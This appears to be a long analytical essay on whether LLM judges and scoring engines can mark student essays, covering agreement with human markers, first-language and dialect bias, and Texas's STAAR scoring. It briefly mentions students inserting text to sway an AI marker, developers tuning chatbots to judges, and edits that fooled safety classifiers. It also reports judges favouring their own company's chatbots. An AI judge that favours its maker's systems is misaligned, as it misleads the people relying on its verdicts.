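Markers have more definite things to look for in science answers, but a judge can still spot the right words and miss the reasoning. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) at the University of Georgia tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, on 12 middle-school science questions. They asked it to write the rules it would use to mark each question, then compared these with rules written by experts. For a question about dye in water, for example, the experts wanted pupils to explain that particles move faster in hotter water.

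When Mixtral was given the experts' rules for the other 11 questions, its own rules overlapped with the experts' by 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Also giving it a few marked answers to the question cut the overlap to 0.35. Many of the new rules mentioned a topic but required no reasoning. One checked only whether the pupil's model showed the water molecules before and after heating.

In the University of Georgia's account of the study, Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, gives the example of a pupil who writes that the temperature increases. The LLM treats this as evidence that the pupil knows the particles move faster. A teacher wouldn't, because the pupil hasn't written that.

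The researchers then had Mixtral mark 100 answers to each question with different sets of rules.

| Rules given to Mixtral | Overlap with the experts' rules | Answers given the same level as by humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% |
| Mixtral's own, after seeing marked answers | 0.35 | 48.4% |
| Mixtral's own, without marked answers | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| The experts' | 1.00 | 50.4% |

Rules that mostly looked for keywords were only two percentage points less accurate than rules that tested reasoning, a small gap given how much accuracy varied between questions. Wu and colleagues explain that pupils who use the keywords have usually understood the science. They warn that pupils may learn to write the keywords alone, and the marks would then be no more useful than the word counter's were in its second year.

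All the accuracy figures are low. Most of the tasks had three possible levels, with equal numbers of answers at each, so Mixtral did little or no better than guessing when it had no rules. Mixtral is also an old model, and the rules it wrote on request may not be the ones it followed when marking. The comparison between sets of rules is still useful, because it shows how little we can learn from an accuracy figure about what a judge bases its marks on.

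### Does writing more earn more?

The evidence on length seems contradictory. Mathew and colleagues found that models gave short essays higher marks than people did, but older scoring engines often gave higher marks for length alone. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, cite a 2025 study in which repeating an essay's text raised a neural scoring engine's marks by an average of 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6.

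Walsh and Ivan ran a similar test on a newer system that marks short answers about teamwork and other personal skills. GPT-5-series models identify relevant features in each answer, and a statistical formula trained on human marks turns those features into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 students' answers in various ways and marked them again.

| Change to the answer | Average words | Average score |
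|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Description of the scenario added | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental added | 66 | 3.28 |
| Answer moved to another question about the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
| Answer moved to a question about a different skill | 54 | 1.69 |

Padding did not raise marks, and repetition lowered them. A judge that doesn't reward extra words can still give longer essays higher marks on average across a whole class, because students who write more usually also make more points.

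The system responded less well to some changes that mattered. Adding a memorised sentence raised the average score by 0.17. Answers to the wrong question kept about two thirds of their marks above the minimum when both questions tested the same skill. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that administers the test. They studied a trained scoring engine, so the results may not apply to a chatbot with a rubric.

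Spelling had little effect on this system's scores, which barely moved until the researchers had randomly changed more than 30% of the characters. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two models on 180 constructed answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing. By contrast, grammar errors, informal language and non-native phrasing lowered both models' essay marks, with medium to very large effects, even though the prompt told the models to ignore style. The same changes had little effect on marks for mathematics and programming.

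A likely reason for the difference is that the systems had to look for different things. A suggestion for settling a quarrel is recognisable even when the spelling is terrible, but style can influence an overall judgment of an essay much more.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

A penalty for non-native phrasing affects some students far more than others, and it can be hard to see in an average. Suppose a model marks 1,000 essays, 50 of them by second-language writers. If it gives each of those 50 essays 6 marks too few and is right on average for the rest, its overall bias is only −0.3 marks.

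*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* used TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages, with 1,100 essays for each language. The fine-tuned Gemma model put similar shares of German and Japanese speakers' essays in the right band, but it made very different mistakes on the two groups' essays.

| Essays placed in the same band as by human markers | German speakers | Japanese speakers |
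|---|---|---|
| All essays | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Essays in the middle band | 63.6% | 91.9% |
| Essays in the high band | 85.6% | 51.6% |

The model put nearly half of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays in a lower band. Within each band, it gave higher scores to German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers as a group than to Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers. The gap in the middle band was 0.33 marks on a 0–5 scale. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain these differences, because the model treated Korean and Spanish speakers differently even though they had written almost equal numbers of those essays.

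Gayed, who ran the study, gives two possible explanations. The bands are wide, so the European speakers' essays may have been better than the others in the same band. Or the model may have reacted to sentence structures and errors typical of a writer's first language, in ways the rubric doesn't justify.

The shares of essays in each band can be used to estimate roughly how much of the gap reflects real differences in quality. If marks in each group follow a normal distribution, the European speakers' middle-band essays should be about 0.1 marks better on average, because that group did better on the test overall. Errors in the human marks increase the expected difference, because a middling mark is more likely to be too low if the writer comes from a stronger group. If the human marks have a reliability of 0.7, the expected difference is about 0.2 marks. Real differences in quality could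 therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Evidence is mixed on whether prompted models' marking varies with a writer's first language. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o mark thousands of American school essays and, in separate sessions, guess whether each writer was a native English speaker. On some topics, its scoring errors were larger for non-native writers it had correctly identified. This doesn't prove that recognising the writers affected the marking, because essays with more obvious traces of another language may be both easier to identify and harder to mark accurately. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's bias did not vary significantly with first language.

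Older scoring engines are not necessarily fairer than LLMs. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that, on essays by English learners, a traditional scoring model differed more from human markers overall than LLMs did, though the LLMs showed subtler disparities.

Most of the evidence on dialects comes from studies of tasks other than marking. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that models tend to prefer standard American phrasing to valid African American English, even when the user writes in the dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports bias against the dialect in reward models, which developers use to train chatbots.

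*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) is the most relevant to schools that compare essays in pairs. In one example, a model was given two tweets with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in African American English. It rated the standard version 4 for articulation and the other 2, but gave both a 3 for intelligence. If this happens with essays, pairwise comparison could be less fair to dialect speakers than marking one essay at a time. None of these three studies involved marking student work, so this remains a risk to test for.

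Information about the student can also change a mark. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing alongside different descriptions of the student. It gave lower scores when the description mentioned a low income or an under-performing school. The model is obsolete, and a department can avoid the problem by leaving such details out of the prompt, but it can't remove signs of a student's first language or dialect from the essay.

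Comparing a model with human markers doesn't reveal any bias they share. A fairer test would use a course where marks aren't meant to depend on language, and give the model two versions of the same essay, one with the grammar and phrasing of a second-language writer and one without.

### When students write for the machine

The word counter failed because students learned its rule. It is harder to guess what raises a real model's marks, but students can experiment by giving a chatbot far more drafts than they could ask an examiner to mark. Suppose a student produces ten equally good versions of an essay, and the model's marks for them vary with a standard deviation of 2 marks. The highest mark will be about 3 marks above the average of the ten, so the student can gain those marks by submitting that version, without improving the essay.

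Students may not need to write their essays at all, because a chatbot can supply polished prose on request, and human markers using a rubric can reward it. In a small Korean experiment, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored 24 essays by LLMs and six by students, and the LLM essays scored higher. The readers had helped to write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from LLMs, and six student essays are too few to represent a country's pupils. Still, fluent, well-organised text can evidently meet a rubric's criteria without showing that a student has learned anything, and replacing human markers with machines won't solve that problem.

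Students may also include text aimed at influencing the model rather than answering the question.

Testing the machine on a department's own essays from last year won't detect any of these changes if those students expected a human reader. A department that introduces machine marking needs new human marks for work by students who know a machine will mark it, and it needs to repeat the comparison as students get used to machine marking.

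### The case for judging by results

Supporters of machine marking can reply that a marker's method doesn't matter if its marks are right. A mark is useful if it predicts how well a pupil will write next year, or what a panel of experts would decide. Human markers respond to style too. Walsh and Ivan cite research in which trained markers gave very different scores to texts with and without spelling errors. Examiners also can't fully explain their own judgments of an essay.

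The best evidence for this view from schools comes from No More Marking, a company that sells writing assessments, where Christodoulou is director of education and Wheadon is chief executive. It uses pairwise comparison, and a statistical model turns the judges' many choices into a scale. The company has used AI judges alongside human ones for about a year. In April 2026 Christodoulou and Wheadon reported three main results:

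- Two human judges agree on which piece of creative writing is better about 85% of the time, and AI judges agree with human ones 82–83% of the time.
- When some schools used AI judges and others used human ones, the correlations between pupils' results in successive assessments were very similar.
- Among Australian pupils, the AI judges' scores rose quickly in the early years and then more slowly, which matches the pattern that earlier research led the company to expect.

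After every assessment, Christodoulou also reads the best and worst pieces and those on which humans and AI disagreed most. She reports that most of these disagreements come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by poor handwriting, and that she has found no systematic way to trick the AI judges.

These results make it unlikely that the AI judges are doing something absurd, but such results are easier to get than they look. A judge that only counted words would also produce scores that rise with age, because older children write more. Its scores in successive assessments would be correlated too, because some children habitually write more than others.

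It would even do fairly well on pairs. If a marker's scores have a correlation of r with human judgments, and both are normally distributed, the two will agree on the better of two randomly chosen essays with a probability of

½ + arcsin(r) / π

The word counter would agree with humans on 77% of pairs if its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with theirs, which is about what Rangel and Davalos found for length. No More Marking's AI judges do better than that, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the pupils and pairs are different. Christodoulou's reading is stronger evidence, because a reader would soon notice if a word counter had put long, dull stories at the top of the list. But one expert looking for tricks is a much weaker test than thousands of students whose grades depend on finding them.

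The argument from prediction is strongest when nobody's grade is at stake. A school that wants to know whether its pupils' writing has improved since last year can use any measure that reliably tracks writing quality, as long as nobody has a reason to manipulate it. Prediction can't justify a grade in the same way. Family income also predicts later results, but no university would award marks for it, because a grade is supposed to describe the student's work.

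Christodoulou still wants humans involved in marking essays, because students should learn to write in ways that other people appreciate. No More Marking's AI assessments include human judges for that reason.

A department can test what its LLM judge rewards by editing some essays and having the judge mark them again. If the rubric is about argument, correcting the spelling in a history essay or adding 300 words of repetition shouldn't raise the mark much. Removing the evidence from two paragraphs, or reversing the conclusion so that it contradicts the rest of the essay, should lower it. A judge that marked by word count would fail this test because it would give the repetitive essays higher marks. Two historians would need to confirm that each edit has the intended effect on quality, but 30 essays would be enough to reveal a large failure.

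## From research use to grading, premise by premise

A department can gather evidence about its own judge by editing and re-marking essays. The argument that universities can skip this work and use LLM judges in place of people, because AI researchers already do, depends on six separate premises. Some have much better evidence than others.

### The 2023 study

Much of the confidence in LLM judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes, each for the better answer or a tie. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted it as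 a tie.

| Answers to the first questions | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The results for the follow-up questions were similar, except that GPT-4 was slightly behind people when ties counted (66% versus 67%). The researchers compared GPT-4 with individual voters rather than an average of several, so the comparison didn't give GPT-4 an advantage.

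The well-known figure of "over 80% agreement" excludes ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons and can make a weak judge look good. A second test used about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time and an early version of Claude 84%. With ties, the figures were 64% and 53%.

Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. Many essays in a class are close in quality, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to marking.

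GPT-4 also scored answers one at a time, as a marker would. But the researchers used those scores only to see which answer in a pair scored higher. They tested whether GPT-4 put answers in the same order as people did, but didn't check whether the scores themselves were right.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) has since tested 21 newer judges on the same questions, in March and April 2026. Excluding pairs that people called ties, GPT-4o (2024) agreed with people 83% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) 85%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, they scored 67% and 96%. Newer models are therefore much better at recognising a correct answer but hardly better at predicting which answer a person will prefer, probably because people's preferences differ.

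Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on these questions corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.5. Most of that drop seems to come from counting ties. Without ties, if the two verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. With ties as a third equally common verdict, the 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found gives (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49.

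### How researchers check judges now

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract details from 3,334 conference papers about systems that generate text. Of the 2025 papers, 46% used an LLM judge and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% compared the judge with people, or about a third of those that used an LLM judge.

When researchers do check a judge, the checks vary widely:

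- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with five experts. The kappas between judge and experts, from 0.77 to 0.84, fall within the range found between pairs of experts.
- *AuthTrace* (2026) relies mainly on one person, who scored 200 answers on a four-point scale. The correlation with the main judge was 0.78.
- *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has three graduate students label 50 items for each task. It uses a test that asks whether the model represents the rest of the group about as well as each student does, with some allowance for the model being cheaper.

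Fifty items may be enough for a minor measurement in a research paper, but no exam board would approve an examiner on that basis.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) criticize this practice most directly in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. They identify four assumptions behind the use of LLM judges and object to each.

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| A judge can stand in for human judgment | Researchers collect human judgments inconsistently, so agreement with them may mean little |
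| LLMs are capable evaluators | Models often apply their own reading of the criteria and confuse one criterion with another |
| Judges make evaluation scalable | Developers use related models to train systems and to test them, which can inflate results |
| Judges are cheap | The price leaves out costs such as lost work for human annotators and energy use |

Their example for the first objection is SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 and compared five summaries at once. Later researchers checked LLM judges against those ratings but used different scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One study used its own definition of fluency, and another included none.

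This is a position paper based on frequently cited work, so it shows how LLM judges could be invalid but doesn't measure how often they are. The first two assumptions matter more for grading than the other two, scale and low cost, which are reasons to want machine marking but not evidence that a mark is right.

### The argument in full

The case for moving from research to grading runs as follows:

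1. LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.
2. What is true of judging text written by models is also true of judging students' work.
3. A judge that is accurate on average is accurate enough for a decision about one person.
4. The judge's errors are random, or someone can correct them.
5. Agreement with human markers shows that the judge is measuring the right quality.
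6. People don't change what they write because of the judge.

Therefore, LLM judges may decide students' grades.

If one premise is false for a course, the argument fails for that course. The judge might still mark the course well, but someone would have to show that another way.

### Premise 1: judges match human agreement

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges on scoring answers to factual questions. Human markers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of the models reached the level of agreement that the study counts as human.

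But a judge can match one group of people and not another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used two sets of ratings of the same 1,600 SummEval summaries, one from three experts and the other from five crowdworkers. The scores of one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

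The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so carelessness doesn't explain this. The experts' ratings were no better than the model's at predicting the crowdworkers', so the two groups were evidently rating different things. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts also had a second round in which they could see one another's scores, and Narayanan can't say which difference mattered. The lesson for a university is to compare an LLM judge with the people whose standard the mark is supposed to reflect. Even trained examiners can apply different standards, as the Thai bar exam showed.

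An LLM judge can also agree well with people overall but poorly on clear cases. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted items by how much people agreed about them. On summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo fell significantly short of human agreement on the items where people agreed most, which should be the easiest for a competent judge.

### Premise 2: student work is like model output

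The best evidence that accuracy can carry over to students' work comes from studies that tested LLM judges on such work. On a Saudi computer vision exam, for example, Gemini 3 Flash's marks differed less from those of the two human markers than the markers' own marks differed from each other. But because these results come from testing on student work, they don't justify skipping such tests.

There is also direct evidence against the premise. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the right mark to 68% of model-written mathematics answers but only 38% of students' answers. Performance doesn't carry over reliably even between sets of model-written answers. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the questions from 2023 and 20th on JudgeBench.

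Most of the research also looks at how judges compare answers, not how they mark them. Zheng and colleagues expected scores for single answers to vary more than comparisons when the judge model changes. Sunkavalli later found that scores dropped by 133 points out of 1,000 between two versions of Claude.

### Premise 3: accuracy on average is enough

Researchers usually want to know which of two systems is better, and for that they can tolerate large errors on single answers. Suppose a judge marks out of 100 and its errors are random, with a standard deviation of 8 marks. It marks 1,000 answers from each of two chatbots, and one chatbot's answers are really one mark better on average. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

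√(8² / 1,000 + 8² / 1,000) = 0.36 marks

The true difference is almost three times that, so the judge will put the right chatbot first more than 99% of the time. If the researchers also want to predict results on new questions, they have to allow for differences between questions, but the judge's errors will still mostly cancel out.

Suppose the same judge marks an essay that deserves 68, two marks below a First. It will give 70 or more if its error is at least +2, a quarter of a standard deviation, which happens about 40% of the time. A student who deserves 72 has the same chance of missing a First. With only one essay, there are no other errors to cancel this one out. Marking the essay 1,000 times wouldn't help either, because a model tends to repeat its error on the same text.

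An error of 8 marks is realistic. It corresponds to a mean absolute error of 6.4, which is within the range of 5.0 to 8.6 for the models that marked the psychology assignments from three English universities. Those figures include errors in the human marks.

Human markers are also unreliable near a boundary. Marks at Nottingham had a standard deviation of 6.8. If two markers' marks correlated at 0.72, each marker would have an error of about 6.8 × √(1 − 0.72) = 3.6 marks. The table compares the judge with a marker whose error is 4 marks.

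| Mark the essay deserves | Chance of a First, error of 8 marks | Chance of a First, error of 4 marks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11% | 1% |
| 65 | 27% | 11% |
| 68 | 40% | 31% |
| 72 | 60% | 69% |
| 75 | 73% | 89% |

For the student on 68, the choice between these two markers changes the odds modestly. It matters more to students further from the boundary. The less accurate marker is more than twice as likely to give a First by mistake to an essay worth 65, and more than twice as likely to deny one to an essay worth 75.

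User votes show the same contrast between averages and single cases. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which Chatbot Arena users had already voted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with users on single pairs of answers, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30. But users had a statistically clear favourite in 23 pairs of chatbots, and each of these two judges picked the same favourite in 22 of them.

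Many verdicts together can identify the better chatbot reliably even if single verdicts are often wrong. If each verdict has a 60% chance of favouring the better chatbot, that chatbot will lose a vote of 100 verdicts only about 2% of the time. Some of the disagreement on single pairs also comes from unusual votes by users, since only one person voted on each pair.

Averaging also improved agreement in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), where judges rated the behaviour of 25 models on five traits. On single samples, correlations between their ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging all of each model's samples raised agreement substantially, though it remained poor for deference.

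Averaging removes random error but not bias. If a judge gives every answer 3 marks too many, both chatbots' averages rise by 3 and the difference between them is still correct. But a First still starts at 70, so the student who deserves 68 has a 55% chance of getting one. If the judge were 3 marks too harsh, the chance would be 27%.

Even a comparison goes wrong if the judge's bias differs between the two sides. Suppose the judge gives one chatbot's answers two extra marks because it likes their style, but they are really one mark worse than the other chatbot's. They will appear to be one mark better, and collecting more answers will make that wrong result look more certain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) argues that researchers should validate each comparison, because a judge's errors can preserve, inflate or reverse a difference.

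Han and Kim found biases of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all favoured their own company's chatbots more than users did. GPT-6 Luna's judgments supported a clear conclusion about only 14 of the 23 pairs of chatbots, and half of those conclusions were wrong. So even researchers can't assume that an LLM judge is accurate on average.

Studies that use judges for averages often acknowledge this limit. *AuthTrace* describes its judge's verdicts on single pieces of evidence as reliable enough for computing overall figures, and reports that the judge's disagreements with the human annotator didn't consistently favour any system. That is the right check for comparing systems, but grading requires checking how often the judge puts a student on the wrong side of a grade boundary.

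### Premise 4: errors are random or correctable

Researchers have good methods for correcting averages. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a judge rate everything and people rate a sample. In the simplest version, researchers measure how far the judge's marks are from the human marks in a random sample, then adjust the overall average by that amount. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses information about how often a judge accepts bad answers and how often it accepts good ones.

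The second method shows what a correction can and can't do for students. Suppose 1,000 students take a test. The judge passes 95% of those who deserve to pass and, wrongly, 20% of those who don't. It passes 740 students. The true pass rate is then

(0.74 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.72

The corrected pass rate is accurate, so the university now knows that 720 students deserved to pass. It also knows that the judge gave about 92 students the wrong result, failing about 36 who should have passed and passing about 56 who should have failed. But it doesn't know which students these are, so their results are still wrong.

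Rewriting a checklist can prevent some of a judge's errors. In Zhu's test with science answers, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five lines might have removed more than a quarter of the errors. This is much easier with a checklist than with an overall judgment of an essay, where errors can't be traced to a particular line.

A second judge may not catch the first one's mistakes. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku and Flash-Lite, which come from different companies, were wrong about the same one of the 23 pairs, so checking one against the other corrected nothing. The three smaller judges all disagreed with the user's vote on 15.8% of the answer pairs where each picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This figure overstates their shared errors, because an odd user vote makes all the judges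 appear wrong together. But the psychology assignments and Kohli's experiment also suggest that models make many of the same mistakes.

### Premise 5: agreement shows the right quality

Agreement is some evidence of validity. If a judge's marks had nothing to do with historical argument, they would be unlikely to match the marks of historians who were assessing it. But a judge can agree with experts for the wrong reasons, as the word counter did.

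This happens with the collections that researchers use to validate judges. Chen and colleagues found that scorers that couldn't detect the quality being labelled still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections. Chance can account for part of that, but a judge's agreement rate needs to be well above this level before it is much evidence that the judge detects the quality.

Overall agreement is also weak evidence of agreement on separate criteria. In a subset of 70 papers that Yang, Feldhus and their colleagues read by hand, LLM judges' scores correlated fairly highly with people's scores for overall quality, but the typical correlation for fluency and coherence was about 0.4 or lower. A department that wants an LLM to mark each criterion needs evidence of agreement on each one.

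### Premise 6: people don't adapt

The evidence on whether known tricks fool LLM judges is encouraging. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them by repeating each list in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answers 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found at most a negligible correlation between length and verdict in each.

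A judge that resists old tricks can still be vulnerable to new ones. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which small changes to harmful text led safety-screening models to classify up to 100% of it as harmless. Developers also tune their chatbots to score well with particular judges, and students have at least as much reason to find out what a judge scores highly.

### The same judge in five settings

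*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) responds to the earlier critique with 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. The questions cover what the judge is for, who will use its results and what harm a wrong result could do. A judge can be good enough for one purpose and not for another, so the six premises need to be tested for particular uses.

**Practice feedback** is the easiest case. A student who gets a practice mark of 62 for an essay worth 68 has lost nothing permanent and can ask a teacher. The main danger is a consistent error that teaches a bad habit, such as writing longer sentences. Students may not notice the error, because a model's explanation can be persuasive. When voters in the 2023 study disagreed with GPT-4 and were then shown its reasoning, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

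**A pass-or-fail quiz** is harder, but the teacher can control much of the risk. The judge in Zhu's test made the right decision on 96% of answers with a pass mark of 4 out of 10, and on 90% with a pass mark of 6. The average correct score was 5.45, so a pass mark of 6 put many answers close to the line. A teacher can reduce wrong decisions by choosing a pass mark that few students score near, and can let students who fail try again.

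Retakes don't fix wrongful passes. These were the more common error here because the judge accepted about a tenth of the points that were missing from the answers. Such errors may be acceptable in a weekly vocabulary quiz but not in a test of laboratory safety. The judge also returned no usable verdicts on two of the 15 questions, so someone would have to mark those by hand in a real quiz.

**Degree classification** depends on many marks, so errors partly cancel if they are independent. In that case, a typical error of 8 marks on each of 16 pieces of work shrinks to 2 marks in the average, and a student whose average should be 68 has a 16% chance of reaching 70.

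But suppose one model marks everything, and half the variance in its errors comes from something about the student's writing that affects every piece. The error in the average is then √(32 + 32 / 16) = 5.8 marks, and the chance of reaching 70 is 37%, almost as high as for a single essay.

**Admissions essays** seem better suited to an LLM judge, because the university is comparing applicants and a constant bias cancels out. Random errors still matter a lot when places are scarce. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and the judge's scores correlate with an expert panel's at 0.70, the testing industry's usual minimum. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the judge's top 100 will include only about 47 of the panel's top 100. A second panel would do no better if its scores also correlated with the first panel's at 0.70.

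Applicants, however, normally apply to several universities. If each of five human readers has an independent 30% chance of wrongly rejecting someone, all five will do so about 0.2% of the time. If all five universities use the same model with the same prompt, one error could lead all five to reject the same applicant. Applicants also have months to revise their essays with a chatbot's help, and universities rarely agree on what the essay should measure.

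**Expert-domain scoring** means marking work that only specialists can judge. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five models' scores with experts' scores on four collections of such work or similar work. One contained 235 argumentative essays by American school pupils. The other three contained output from AI systems, including 48 answers to specialist biology questions.

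For comparison, three people without relevant expertise each marked 47 of the essays, and three more each marked all 48 biology answers. The table gives average errors as a percentage of the scale. The LLM results come from a simple prompt with a rubric.

| Marker | School essays | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 26.3% |
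| Non-experts | 15.9% | 18.7% |

On the essays that both marked, GPT-4.1 was significantly more accurate than the non-experts. On biology, its advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individual markers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a smaller average error than the non-experts on the essays but a much larger one on biology. More elaborate prompting methods generally didn't help.

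The report reasonably recommends LLM judges as a replacement or supplement for non-expert markers in large-scale tests of AI systems, where they cost less than a thousandth as much. But the markers in its comparison were administrative assistants, whereas a university would be replacing lecturers. The report doesn't give the typical difference between two experts' marks, so it can't show whether any model was as good as an expert. All five models are now old, and the researchers advise testing a judge against experts in the field before using it.

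### Machines already mark high-stakes tests

Supporters of machine marking have a better argument than the one from research practice. Scoring engines trained on human marks already help to decide the results of high-stakes tests, so a machine's mark can be good enough to count. Anyone who thinks only a person could mark an important essay has to explain why it is wrong to use the engines in those tests.

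This reply answers a blanket objection, but it doesn't support the six-premise argument. Developers train and test each engine on answers from the exam it will mark, so they don't rely on evidence that it was good at judging chatbots. The example therefore supports using a prompted LLM only after someone has shown separately that it works for the exam it will mark.

A university that collects this evidence no longer needs the argument from research. It might still use published results to choose which models to test, but it should be careful, because in Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and cheaper model, agreed with users better than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

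## Human review, rules and appeals where marks count

Scoring engines already help decide results in some places, including Texas, where a machine alone scores nearly three quarters of the written answers in state reading and writing tests. People score the rest. How well this human scoring protects pupils depends on which answers people read and whether they see the machine's score first.

### How Texas divides the work

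In spring 2024, Texas pupils in grades 3 to 8 and in two high-school English courses wrote 9.7 million answers to 24 test questions, eight of them essays. Pupils generally have to pass the high-school tests to graduate. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how Cambium Assessment's scoring engine and human readers shared the scoring, and presents Cambium's evaluation of its own product.

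Cambium trains the engine separately for each question, rather than prompting a general LLM. The engine measures features such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety, along with the meaning of the answer. Cambium first trained it on human-scored answers from earlier trials of the questions. After the live test closed, Cambium retrained it on human scores from that test and used the new version to rescore every answer.

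On essays, two readers each give up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions, and Texas adds their scores together. Cambium imitates this with two models, one for each reader.

An answer goes to a person for one of three reasons:

- **Random choice:** about a tenth of the answers that the engine can score go to readers as a check.
- **An unusual answer or score:** for example, the engine gives points to a very short essay, or its two models disagree by more than a point.
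- **Low confidence:** a separate model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a human score, and the lowest tenth go to readers.

The readers don't see the engine's score, and their score replaces it. Both versions of the engine could flag answers for human scoring, so people scored 28.2% of the answers in total.

Simple rules also gave some essays a zero without sending them to a reader. These rules covered blank essays, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that mostly copied the question or the reading passage. About one essay in ten got a zero this way, and nearly one in six in grade 3.

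### Agreement in Texas

Cambium applied the testing industry's usual limits. For short answers, it also required the engine's rate of exact agreement with human scores to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two people. All 24 questions passed on the random sample. The table compares that sample with the low-confidence answers.

| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
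|---|---|---|
| Short answers: two people gave the same score | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Short answers: engine matched the human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Essay ideas, 0–6: engine matched the human score | 49–59% | 33–50% |
| Essay ideas, 0–6: two or more points apart | 7–13% | 10–29% |

The essay rows compare the engine with two readers' combined score, which favours the engine because some of the readers' errors cancel out. But the engine also did well when compared with individual readers. In 15 of 16 comparisons of the eight essays' scores for ideas, the model agreed with its own reader more often than the two readers agreed with each other.

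The random sample included some answers used to train the engine. On answers that Cambium kept out of the training, one of the 16 short questions did not meet the limit for exact agreement. The engine agreed exactly with people on 77.0% of answers to that question, while people agreed with each other on 84.1%. The answers kept out of training were probably easier than average too, because two readers had already agreed on most of them.

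Cambium also checked results for boys, girls, three ethnic groups, poorer pupils and pupils still learning English. Every essay passed for every group, but one short question failed for boys and for English learners.

The engine did much worse on the answers it flagged, so the flags were useful. They didn't catch everything, though. On the grade 6 essay, the engine's score for ideas was at least two points from the human score on 12.9% of the random sample and 29.3% of the low-confidence essays. Apart from the random sample and the unusual cases, about 22% of the essays that the engine could score were low-confidence. If the random sample was typical, the rate among the rest was about

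(12.9 − 0.22 × 29.3) / 0.78 = 8.3%

Human readers would probably have given a noticeably different score to roughly one in twelve of the grade 6 essays that only the machine scored. Some of those differences would be due to the readers' errors.

### Australia says no, and Massachusetts finds a fault

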